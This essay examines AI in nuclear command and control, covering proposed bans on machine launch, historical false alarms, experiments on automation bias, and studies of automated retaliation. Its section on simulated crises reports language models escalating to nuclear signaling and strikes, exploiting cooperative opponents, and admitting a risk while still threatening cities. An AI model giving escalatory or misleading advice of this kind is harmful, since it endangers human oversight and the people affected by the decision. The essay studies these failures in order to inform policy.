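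O'Brien also doubts that software could cope with the data. Lowther and McGiffin mention a program that became the world's best player of the board game Go. O'Brien replies that the position of every piece in Go is certain, whereas software in a nuclear crisis would have to reconstruct events from missing and misleading data. An enemy would feed false information to American sensors before the crisis and might destroy many of them in the early fighting. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, made the related point to Field that an early-warning algorithm would have to rely entirely on simulated data.

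Horowitz also questions the need for speed. A country that can retaliate after absorbing an attack does not have to respond within minutes. Lowther and McGiffin reply, as Field notes, that a second strike means a first strike has already happened. But an automatic launch would not stop the first strike either. It would help only if the threat of it deterred the attack, or if its missiles destroyed weapons the enemy had kept in reserve.

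The harder problem for their critics is who would give the order if the president and his successors were dead. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, backup communications, and in-flight refueling for the president's aircraft. He also suggests giving submarine captains sealed letters with instructions to follow if the government is destroyed. Such letters could amount to pre-delegation, which means giving other people advance authority to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. Pre-delegation has its own risks, but a captain who opens a letter can still look for evidence that the war is real. If these measures work, the United States can protect itself against the loss of its leaders without a machine that launches on warning.

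### A human final decision is too little

Another group of critics argues that a person at the end of the process is a poor safeguard if machines have shaped everything before it. Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, made this case to an assembly of Nobel laureates in Italy in July 2026. In the association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), he argues that AI in nuclear operations will probably raise the risk of miscalculation because people will lose effective control over decisions. He says AI is attractive because it handles more information faster, but that this speed may endanger human oversight of the key decisions and of "the plans that support them".

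Kimball cites two STRATCOM commanders. In October 2024, the commander at the time said that advanced AI and data analytics improved the country's deterrence posture. In March 2026, the current commander said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they helped it analyze vast streams of data. Neither described a machine that launches weapons, and STRATCOM analyzes data for much besides early warning. Still, their remarks suggest that AI will affect what officers and presidents know well before anyone proposes to let it launch a missile.

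A final human decision may be worth little if software has already narrowed the options. Suppose planners have prepared twelve options for a regional war. During a crisis, software ranks them by expected damage to the enemy and shows the president the top three. The other nine include a warning strike on an empty stretch of ocean, which ranked low because it destroys nothing. The president studies the three options carefully and chooses the smallest. He has made a real decision that satisfies a ban on machine launch, but the software has removed the mildest option, and he may never learn that it existed.

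Warning software could distort the decision even more, because a president who wrongly believes that missiles are on their way may see no reason to wait. Horowitz worries about automation bias in early warning. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a report of incoming American missiles was false. Horowitz told Field his concern was that a future Petrov might not use his judgment, or "that there is no Petrov". A law that requires human control only over the launch decision would prevent neither outcome.

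People who accept this argument propose different remedies. One is to extend legal limits to the earlier steps, as Gillibrand's clause on targeting and Schiff's on informing the president would. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft includes a milder proposal by Kelly and Tom Cotton, a Republican, for the Pentagon to assess how the use of AI affects the "retention of essential warfighter skills". The assessment would only measure the problem. Those skills matter for early warning because an officer who has stopped reading raw radar tracks will find it hard to tell when the software has misread them.

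The main objection to such limits is that AI may also prevent mistakes. Software like O'Brien's example could connect two reports that analysts had missed, and a good classifier might flag that an apparent attack resembles a known sensor fault. A complete ban on AI in warning would lose these benefits. A rule that officers must see the underlying evidence, and must practice judging it without the software, would address Kimball's concern about oversight more directly. Such a rule would be harder to write and enforce than a ban on machine launch, so the White House's complaint about measuring "human involvement" has some merit here.

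Others would remove the time pressure by giving up launch under attack, which would also let officers question what the software reported. This is close to the first alternative in Lowther and McGiffin's article, which accepts a stronger second strike as one way to cope with short warning, though they dislike the loss of American lives it would involve. Both sides see a president with only a few minutes to decide as a weak point in the system. Lowther and McGiffin would have the decision made at a calmer time before the crisis, while opponents of launch under attack would wait until after the attack, when it is certainly real.

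Another remedy is to change who decides on first use. At Stanford in 2022, Lieu argued for the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, which would require a president to get a declaration of war from Congress before using nuclear weapons first. The act would not apply in self-defense, Stanford News (2022) reported. Lieu also proposed a policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

That exception limits how much the act would help with AI. The act would restrain a president who wanted to start a nuclear war, whatever advice he had received. It would probably not restrain one who acted on a false warning from faulty software that Russian missiles were in the air, because he would believe he was acting in self-defense. Requiring a second person to agree would cover both cases. Buck's remark that "probably more than one" human should decide is consistent with such a requirement, but the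 bill he sponsored requires only human control, and Slotkin wants the decision to stay with the president.

Opponents of limits on the president's authority appeal to deterrence. *Should Presidential Command over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, argues that speed, stealth and nimble deliberation are central to deterrence, and that the United States should avoid any change that could undermine it. The argument is most persuasive for a response to an attack, when there might not be time to get a second signature. It is less persuasive for first use, when no missiles are in flight and the president usually has time to consult.

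These proposals could also make a ban harder to pass. A rule against machine launch takes no power from the president and has attracted Republican support. A bill that also ended launch under attack or required Congress to approve a first strike would probably lose much of that support. Markey and Lieu kept their two bills separate, which may have made it easier for Buck to join them on one. However, for people who think the machine's advice is the greater danger, passing only the narrow ban carries a risk, because members of Congress may conclude that they have solved the problem and leave the warning systems alone.

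### Four questions behind the dispute

**Do people catch machine errors?** A ban protects against false alarms only if the people kept in the launch process notice them. If officers and presidents often catch a warning system's mistakes, removing people from the process would be reckless, even to save time. Kimball's concern about oversight becomes more urgent than a ban on machine launch if they usually accept the system's reports.

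Lowther and McGiffin's case for automation depends on an enemy believing that an attack would trigger an automatic response, and being deterred by that belief. If submarines and surviving commanders already make retaliation nearly certain, automating the response adds a risk of accidental war for little benefit.

**Does a statute bind a president?** The sponsors want protection against a later change in policy. But the White House has already claimed that even a notice requirement for reorganizing regional commands infringes on the president's role as commander in chief, and a future president could make a similar claim about a launch ban. If that president could lawfully ignore the ban, a statute would have less practical advantage over a policy.

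**Would other countries follow?** Lowther and McGiffin write that Russia and China "are not constrained by the same moral dilemmas" as Americans. The 2023 bill cites the advice of a commission that hoped both countries would make matching commitments. Even if neither did, a US ban could still prevent an accidental American launch, but it would not prevent a launch caused by a false alarm in a Russian or Chinese machine.

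## Do people catch the errors of warning systems and AI advice?

People caught all four of the best-known false alarms of nuclear attack before anyone ordered a launch. In 1979 and 1980, American officers checked the warning against sensors that the fault had not affected, and in 1995 the Russians had time to see where a rocket was going. The Soviet officer on duty in 1983 had much less information. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, however, American air defense crews shot down friendly aircraft that their computers had misidentified. In a large experiment, people often changed their answers in response to advice that was sometimes wrong.

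### Four false alarms

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (STRATCOM's predecessor) showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers opened a telephone conference and asked the satellite ground stations and radar sites what they were detecting. None had detected a launch, and the officers ruled out an attack after six to eight minutes (accounts differ). By then, fighters had taken off, missile crews had received a preliminary warning, and the president's emergency command aircraft was in the air without him. The officers had not reached the stage of calling the president. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning computers and caused the false alarm. NORAD later built a separate facility for testing software, to keep test data away from the live system.

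In the early hours of 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and then many more. The numbers kept changing, and screens at different command centers disagreed. Bomber crews started their engines and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii, while duty officers checked with NORAD and learned that the sensors had detected nothing. The false report recurred three days later, which helped engineers trace it to a faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar. The warning network constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos.

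Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a call in the middle of the night reporting 220 Soviet missiles, and then another reporting 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from telephoning Carter when a third call told him that the other warning systems showed no attack. Writers often date the story to the 1979 alarm, but the hour and the repeated 2s in the missile counts fit the June 1980 alarm better.

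The Soviet alarm came just after midnight on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, which sharply raised tension with the United States. The early-warning satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Ground radars could not yet confirm it, because missiles from the American interior would take many minutes to come over their horizon. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and the operators watching its images could not see a rocket plume.

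Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm after about five minutes. By his own account he was far from certain, and he had to wait for radar data to confirm his judgment. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellite warning. Petrov had no power to launch anything. If he had reported a real attack, the warning would have gone to the General Staff and then to Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, who was seriously ill. Other people could still have stopped a launch, but they would have had less time and a warning that Petrov had confirmed.

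On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar picked up a rocket carrying instruments to study the northern lights. It had been launched from northern Norway, but it looked like a missile from an American submarine. Officers feared that a single warhead exploding at high altitude might blind their radars before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew. Aides activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, and he consulted his military chiefs while the radar tracked the rocket. After roughly eight minutes, they could see that it was heading away from Russia. This is the only one of the four alarms known to have reached a head of state, although some specialists on Russian forces doubt that Yeltsin was ever close to giving an order.

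### What four cases can show

A perfect record over four cases is weak evidence that people reliably catch serious false alarms. If people caught only half of them, they would still catch four in a row about 6 percent of the time. If they caught 80 percent, they would do so about 41 percent of the time. The record makes a very poor catch rate unlikely, but it is far too short to distinguish 80 percent from 99 percent.

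Survivorship bias also affects the record. If the officers of 1979 had believed their screens and an all-out nuclear war had followed, there might be no historians to describe the mistake. Anyone able to study the question will therefore find no such war in the past, whether officers were good at catching errors or merely lucky. A smaller exchange could have left plenty of historians, however, so the absence of even one mistaken launch is still some evidence that people catch errors. Secrecy hides other cases. Petrov's alarm became public only in the 1990s, and other nuclear states have disclosed little about their own false alarms.

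Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the American alarms for the Armed Services Committee and counted 147 in eighteen months that required officers to assess whether the country might be under attack. Officers dismissed nearly all of them without putting any forces on higher alert. Including these less famous cases would make the sample much larger and improve the record of people catching errors. But most of these signals were probably easy to dismiss, so they are poor evidence about how people handle a convincing one.

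The four cases are more useful as evidence of how people catch errors. In 1979 and 1980, the fault lay between the sensors and the screens, so a call to the sensor sites exposed it. In 1995, the Russians needed a few more minutes of tracking to recognize the error. Petrov could not get data from a second sensor in time, so he relied on general knowledge of what a first strike would look like and how new equipment tends to behave. He was an engineer who only occasionally took a shift as duty officer. He later said that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey orders, and that it was lucky he was on duty that night.

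Software could have made some of these checks. A rule that required both satellites and radars to detect an attack would have rejected the 1983 alarm, and one that checked the raw sensor data would have rejected both American alarms. Separate sensors therefore deserve part of the credit, rather than human judgment. But the officers in 1979 did not need a rule about stray training data to question a report that nobody had expected the system to produce, and to ask the people at the sensor sites about it. An automatic system can make only the checks that its designers thought of or that it happened to learn in training.

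### When people follow the machine

Michael Horowitz, who worried that a future Petrov might not use his judgment, has studied why that might happen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) contrasts automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, with algorithm aversion, or rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. In a warning center, automation bias could lead an officer to report a false alarm as an attack, and algorithm aversion could lead an officer to dismiss a real attack.

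Automation bias is more likely when a machine is usually right. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) describe how regular use gradually builds trust, until operators hand over responsibility and turn their attention elsewhere. Early warning seems likely to have this effect, because an officer may watch a system work properly for years before its first serious error. Feldman and colleagues add that when an alert comes, the pressure to trust it and respond is powerful.

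In March 2003, a Patriot air defense battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the electronic system that should have identified it as friendly had failed. The Patriot crew believed they were the target and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. In April, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. That unit had reportedly left its system in automatic mode, so the missiles fired without a separate order once the crew made the launchers ready.

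Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An error in an automated aid set it off, and an established practice of defaulting to automatic settings made it worse. Feldman and colleagues also list trust in the system as a contributing factor. People in both units could have prevented the shots, but they had almost no time and little evidence beyond what the system gave them.

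The comparison with a Patriot battery is imperfect, because the nuclear warning process has more people, sensors and time. It fits the president better than it fits the warning officers, because he might have only a few minutes, might be a target himself, and would depend on other people's summary of the data. Unlike a Patriot crew, he would probably have had little practice.

Horowitz and Kahn tested automation bias on about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The task resembled a simplified version of the Patriot crews' problem. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft and some or all of its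 features were obscured.

In most test rounds, participants then received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The instructions described the analyst or algorithm either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. Horowitz and Kahn also randomly varied whether the suggestion was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with a suggestion. This understates how readily they gave way, because they had no reason to change their first answer when the suggestion matched it. If right and wrong suggestions were equally common, about half would have contradicted the first answer. Participants would then have given way in nearly half of these disagreements, assuming they never switched when the suggestion matched their answer.

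Horowitz and Kahn estimate that participants with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to follow an algorithm's advice. They changed their answers 25 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Participants' confidence in their own skill also mattered. Those who had got every practice round right switched 18 percent of the time on an algorithm's advice, compared with more than 25 percent for those who had got none right. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points on average.

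These are the rates at which participants changed their answers, and some changes corrected mistakes, so they don't measure error. The differences are also modest, and the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable substitute because fairly junior personnel do this kind of identification. That seems fair for recognizing aircraft but less so for a general assessing a missile attack, especially since earlier research suggests that people become warier of algorithms as the stakes rise.

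The results give some support to training officers thoroughly in how warning software works and where it fails, because a short introduction might leave them in the overconfident middle group. The support is limited because Horowitz and Kahn measured participants' existing knowledge and did not train anyone. The effect of practice scores also supports the proposal that officers practice judging the raw data without the software.

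### Language models in simulated crises

Officers can check a warning system's report against another sensor. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could advise a leader on what to do. Bad advice is harder to catch, because no sensor can show that making a threat is unwise. Researchers have studied what such advice might look like by having models play national leaders in simulated crises.

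The first of these studies, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models that are now long out of date, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, eight fictional countries, all run by copies of the same model, interacted for fourteen simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade negotiations to a nuclear attack. One scenario began peacefully, one with an invasion and one with a cyberattack.

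All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly and unpredictably. They tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. One model, GPT-4-Base, had not had the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, so the researchers presented its results separately. They also warned that their prompts probably affected the models' behavior.

The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and that the framing of the scenario strongly affected their choices. In 2025, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 decisions by language models in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate with or betray the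 other. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results. The advice a government receives could therefore depend on which company's model it buys.

Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, later tested newer models in simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself. In each game, the two players led nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had thirty options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

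The table gives the share of each model's fourteen games in which it reached a given level of escalation.

| Model | Nuclear signaling | Tactical nuclear level or above | Strategic threat or above | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one player reached the tactical level in 95 percent of the games. Both players signaled that they might use nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games too, and the headline of King's College London's press statement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), refers to this second result.

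The figure may still overstate how often the models fired nuclear weapons. Payne appears to count every action at or above a tactical strike on his scale, but two of the higher actions, a threat against cities and a final warning, don't fire anything. He mentions three occasions when a player made such a threat before anyone had used a weapon.

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in only one of its six games without a deadline, but in all eight with one. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory move any of them made was to return its forces to where they had started, which accounted for about 7 percent of all actions. After a nuclear move, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

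Payne is concerned that models already advise human strategists and will do so more as they improve, as he explained in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He doesn't expect anyone to let a chatbot launch missiles.

### Objections to the crisis games

Some of the escalation in Payne's games came from the rules. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, even signaling, an "accident" had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that these accidents could only escalate a crisis. It counts 46 of them, and they caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme, although one choice was a campaign of several tactical strikes and the other was a final warning before a strategic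 attack. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. The 14 percent for GPT-5.2 in the table's last column is therefore a poor measure of the model's own choices.

The scoring also rewarded escalation, because the player who took the more escalatory action usually gained territory, and enough territory won the game. In one scenario, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant total annihilation. A model that attacks under those instructions may simply be playing the game well. The games with deadlines also used different stories from the open-ended games, so, as Payne acknowledges, the effect of the deadline cannot be fully separated from that of the story.

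League and Dawson (2026), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, got a very different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They ran a game about a border dispute between two nuclear states. The AI players set their own goals and could describe any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and avoided it again when League and Dawson gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players started using nuclear weapons only when that side was given an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms.

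League and Dawson suspect the game's structure causes the escalation more than the models' inclinations do. They admit they cannot prove this with three versions of a game and a few runs of each. They propose several hundred runs with a single model, varying the goals and the form of the moves separately. Their result should not reassure anyone about AI advice in a real crisis, because a government would give its AI adviser an objective, and "resolve this on our terms" is a likely one.

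They also explain that more runs alone would not settle the matter, because all copies of a model share the same biases. A thousand games would measure that model's behavior precisely without showing whether its judgment is sound. In their Napoleonic war games, the AI playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the situation in the game. A government that asks one copy of a model to check another copy's advice has the same problem, since the second copy is likely to make the same mistake.

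These games are therefore poor forecasts of a real crisis. Payne's study covers only 21 games, had not been peer reviewed when Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reported on it, and tested models that their developers have since replaced. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI is useful in nuclear analysis for mapping many possible routes to escalation, and that prediction is the wrong standard for it. On that view, a game in which a model behaves badly can be useful even if no real crisis would follow the same course.

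Payne's games show how AI advice could mislead a careful reader. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", then threatened to destroy the enemy's cities on the same turn. An official might take that admission to mean the model had allowed for the risk. Claude was also the best of the three models at predicting its opponents. Two-thirds of its predictions came within 50 points of the opponent's actual move, on a scale where all-out nuclear war scores 1,000. But about 6 percent underestimated the move by at least 200 points. An adviser with that record could earn an official's trust over weeks of ordinary use and then fail to foresee a nuclear strike.

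The deadline effect is even more worrying, because if a deadline makes a model more aggressive, it does so just when the person reading the advice has the least time to question it. That person would therefore tend to be a weaker safeguard than tests under calm conditions suggested. None of the games measured this, because no person received the advice. A better experiment would put experienced officers through a simulated crisis, plant errors in the AI's advice, and vary how much time and outside evidence the officers had.

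### What a human check is worth

The risk of a mistaken launch depends heavily on the quality of the check, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose a country's warning system produces three serious false alarms in forty years, or 0.075 a year. This rate is an assumption, but not a wildly unrealistic one, since two of the four alarms above were American and two were Soviet or Russian. If the country launched on every alarm, it would launch by mistake about once every thirteen years. The last column of the table assumes that false alarms occur at random at a constant average rate, so the chance of at least one mistaken launch in forty years is 1 − e^(−40 × yearly rate of mistaken launches).

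| Response to an alarm | Mistaken launches a year | Average time to a mistaken launch | Chance of at least one in 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch every time | 0.075 | about 13 years | 95% |
| A person stops half | 0.0375 | about 27 years | 78% |
| A person stops 95% | 0.00375 | about 267 years | 14% |

Both human checks would satisfy a law that requires a person to decide, but one is ten times as safe as the other. Even with the safer check, the chance of an accidental nuclear launch within forty years is roughly one in seven. That is a strong reason to reduce false alarms as well as check them.

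An officer who disbelieved every warning would catch every false alarm but also dismiss every real attack, so the catch rate alone does not show whether a human check is useful. The officer must be able to tell false alarms from real attacks, which requires information that the faulty system did not supply.

Suppose people stop 98 percent of false alarms when independent evidence, such as a separate radar reading, reaches them in time, and only 20 percent when they have nothing but the original warning. If the evidence arrives in time for nine out of ten alarms, they stop about 90 percent of all false alarms, and a mistaken launch happens about once every 136 years. If it arrives in time for only four out of ten, equally competent people stop about 51 percent, and the interval falls to 27 years.

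Adding people helps only if they have different information. Two officers who each catch 80 percent of false alarms would together miss only 4 percent if their errors were unrelated and either could stop the launch. If they are looking at the same corrupted display, the second officer may catch almost nothing the first one misses. Launch crews and Perimeter's duty officers may also add almost no protection, because they have little or no separate evidence about the warning.

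Independent evidence matters most in a crisis, when a false alarm is most believable. Suppose the chance of a real surprise attack in a quiet year is one in a thousand, and the warning system would certainly detect it. With 0.075 false alarms a year, an alarm would have only about a 1.3 percent chance of being real, so an officer who always assumed a fault would nearly always be right. Now suppose the chance of a real attack rises to 5 percent during a month of severe crisis, while false alarms remain as frequent as before. An alarm that month would have about an 89 percent chance of being real. General knowledge like Petrov's, that a surprise attack is unlikely or would look different, would help much less, and only new evidence could expose a false alarm.

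New evidence takes time to arrive, and a president who wants to launch before the missiles land may have less than ten minutes to decide. A ban on machine launch would not add to that time, as critics who think a final human decision is too little rightly say, but it would at least keep a person in a position to use it, along with any extra time that a change in launch policy provided. Petrov had to rely on a hunch because his superiors needed an answer before the radars could confirm or rule out an attack. If they had been willing to wait, the radars would have shown that no missiles were coming.

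## Would automated retaliation deter an attack better?

A government can risk waiting for radar data only if it expects to be able to retaliate afterwards. Supporters of automated retaliation argue that a machine could guarantee retaliation, and that an enemy who knew about it would be less likely to attack. How much a machine would add to deterrence depends on why the enemy might doubt that people would retaliate.

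### Two doubts about retaliation

The people with authority to retaliate may be dead or unable to reach their forces, which is why an attacker might want to kill a country's leaders first. Survivors may also decide not to retaliate, because once their cities are gone, killing millions of people in return would save nobody and might bring another attack on whatever was left. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the strategist Daniel Ellsberg (1968) pointed out that a threat is inherently implausible when carrying it out would hurt the side that made it.

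If it worked, a machine that retaliated by itself would remove both doubts, because neither killing the president nor anyone's second thoughts could prevent retaliation. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, explains how giving up a choice can deter an enemy. If an army has a bridge behind it, the enemy may keep advancing in the hope that the army will retreat. If the army burns the bridge, it has to fight, and the enemy has the last chance to avoid a battle. Schelling thought a country would not be crazy to bind itself to a ruinous threat, as long as the enemy understood the consequences and could control its own actions.

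For a country to retaliate, some of its weapons must survive, somebody must decide to give the order, and the order must reach those weapons. The chance of retaliation is the product of these three chances. The table uses invented numbers. In this example, the automatic system waits for nuclear explosions before it fires, and it works 95 percent of the time if any weapons survive.

| Country's forces | Weapons survive | Order gets through | Leaders choose to retaliate | Retaliation if people decide | Retaliation if automatic |
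|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines at sea, many backup command posts | 99% | 95% | 90% | 85% | 94% |
| Submarines at sea, fragile communications | 99% | 30% | 90% | 27% | 94% |
| A few missiles at known sites | 10% | 95% | 90% | 9% | 10% |

Automated retaliation strengthens deterrence substantially only for a country with weapons likely to survive an attack and communications that might fail. It barely helps a country with a few missiles at known sites, because little would be left to fire after an attack. A system that launched on warning would help that country more, but it would also launch on false alarms.

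Even the difference between 9 and 94 percent may not matter in peacetime. Suppose an attacker gains 1 unit if nobody retaliates and loses 99 units if somebody does. With a chance *p* of retaliation, the attacker's average gain is (1 − *p*) − 99*p* = 1 − 100*p* units, which is negative whenever *p* is above 1 percent. All three countries would therefore deter a rational attacker who could otherwise expect peace.

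In a crisis, the attacker may think that waiting is dangerous too. If it expects to lose 90 units by waiting, because the other side seems about to strike, then attacking first looks better whenever *p*, the chance of retaliation, is below 91 percent. A 94 percent chance would therefore deter it, but an 85 percent chance would not. But an automatic system could also make waiting look worse, since it might fire by mistake. If that risk raised the expected loss from waiting to 95 units, deterrence would require a chance of retaliation above 96 percent, and the automatic system's 94 percent would no longer be enough. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) studies a similar problem, in which each side's fear of being attacked increases the other's.

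### Retaliation and coercion

A threat to answer a nuclear attack is easier to believe than a threat to start a nuclear war over something else. Schelling suggests, as a rough approximation, that threats to defend the homeland are credible even when unstated, while threats to defend places abroad have to be made credible. He recalls that in 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev warned the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks to defend Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically."

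The Soviet Union had good reason not to start a nuclear war over Berlin, so automatic rockets would have made its threat much stronger if Harriman had believed in them. Schelling suspected that Khrushchev may not yet have had missiles to fire at Washington, and he doubted that the United States should rely on a similar performance. Automation therefore seems most useful to a country that uses nuclear threats to coerce others, such as an invader that wants to keep what it has taken.

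A coercive threat does not have to be certain to work. In "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), Schelling (1980) describes two climbers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where he might slip, and the other may give in to make him stop. Switching on an automatic launch system is like moving closer to the edge, because the system might misfire. But this risk pressures the other side to give in only if giving in reduces it. A system that might misfire at any time also endangers a country that complies.

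### Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments

Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested whether automation strengthens a coercive threat, reporting the results in a 2025 preprint, *Out of the Loop*, and a shorter journal article, *Delegating Destruction* (2026). Participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision, while in the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian early warning detects NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on.

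Schwartz and Horowitz expected the automated threat to make participants more willing to back down and more likely to believe that Russia would launch a nuclear attack if NATO crossed Putin's red line. They also expected it to increase the perceived threat from Russia, support for military spending, opposition to nuclear disarmament and fear of a nuclear accident. Five further hypotheses in the preprint compare explicit nuclear threats with a vague warning.

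The experiment was run three times: on 800 members of the British public in September 2023, on about 1,060 in February 2024, and on 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024. In the first version, participants read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The other two versions omitted that sentence because a real system might have an override. Each member of the public saw one of the two nuclear threats, while the MPs saw both in random order.

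| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seems more likely if NATO crosses the line | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| Less support for crossing the line | Yes | Not statistically significant | Yes, by 9 points |
| Accidental nuclear use seems more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

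In the 2023 study, 20 percent of respondents strongly opposed crossing the line after the automated threat, compared with 11 percent after the ordinary one. Between 42 and 47 percent still supported crossing it. Automation had no significant effect on how threatening respondents found Russia or on their views about military spending and disarmament, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed these responses close to their limits.

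Automation made the MPs more willing to back down, even though it did not make them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, and may have wanted to avoid the worst outcome. They may also have thought that pointing to an unprecedented machine would make backing down easier to justify to the public.

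The perceived risk of accidents complicates the case for automated coercion. The MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use after NATO crossed the line at 38.5 percent with Putin in control and 39.1 percent with the machine. They put the chance of accidental use if NATO did not cross the line at 26.3 and 28.2 percent, respectively. If accidents were the only danger after NATO complied, backing down would reduce the risk by about 12 percentage points with Putin in control and 11 with the machine. In the 2023 public study, automation raised both risks by similar amounts, so it added little to the safety people could expect from backing down. People who backed down may have been reacting more to the general danger, or to the idea of a machine in charge, than to the threat itself.

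*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) estimates the effects at 9 to 13 points and calls them "meaningful but modest". It concludes that some governments may feel tempted to automate nuclear threats, but that NATO countries should not do so because of the risks of malfunction, hacking, automation bias and escalation.

### What a survey can show about a crisis

Because the groups were randomly assigned, the differences between them must come from the wording or from chance. The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence that people react to a loss of human control, at least when they first read about it. They are much weaker evidence of what a prime minister would do after days of intelligence briefings, calls with allies and private messages from Moscow. The nine-point effect among MPs also amounts to about ten people, and most MPs would not take part in the government's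 decision.

Participants also knew for certain that the machine was on, which a real leader might doubt more than anything else. Schwartz and Horowitz chose this design to compare strong versions of both threats, and left the effect of uncertainty to later research.

The scenario matters even more for the American debate. The experiments tested whether Russia could use an automated threat to keep NATO out of Estonia, and nobody in them was deciding whether to launch a nuclear attack. Lowther and McGiffin's proposal is meant to deter such an attack on the United States. A threat to retaliate for one is already much easier to believe, so automation would probably add less to it.

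### Proving that the machine exists

An automatic system cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it, yet the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, explain the secrecy by citing former Soviet officers, who said the system was meant to influence Soviet leaders rather than American ones. The best-known historical example therefore doesn't help us judge whether a publicly announced system deters attacks.

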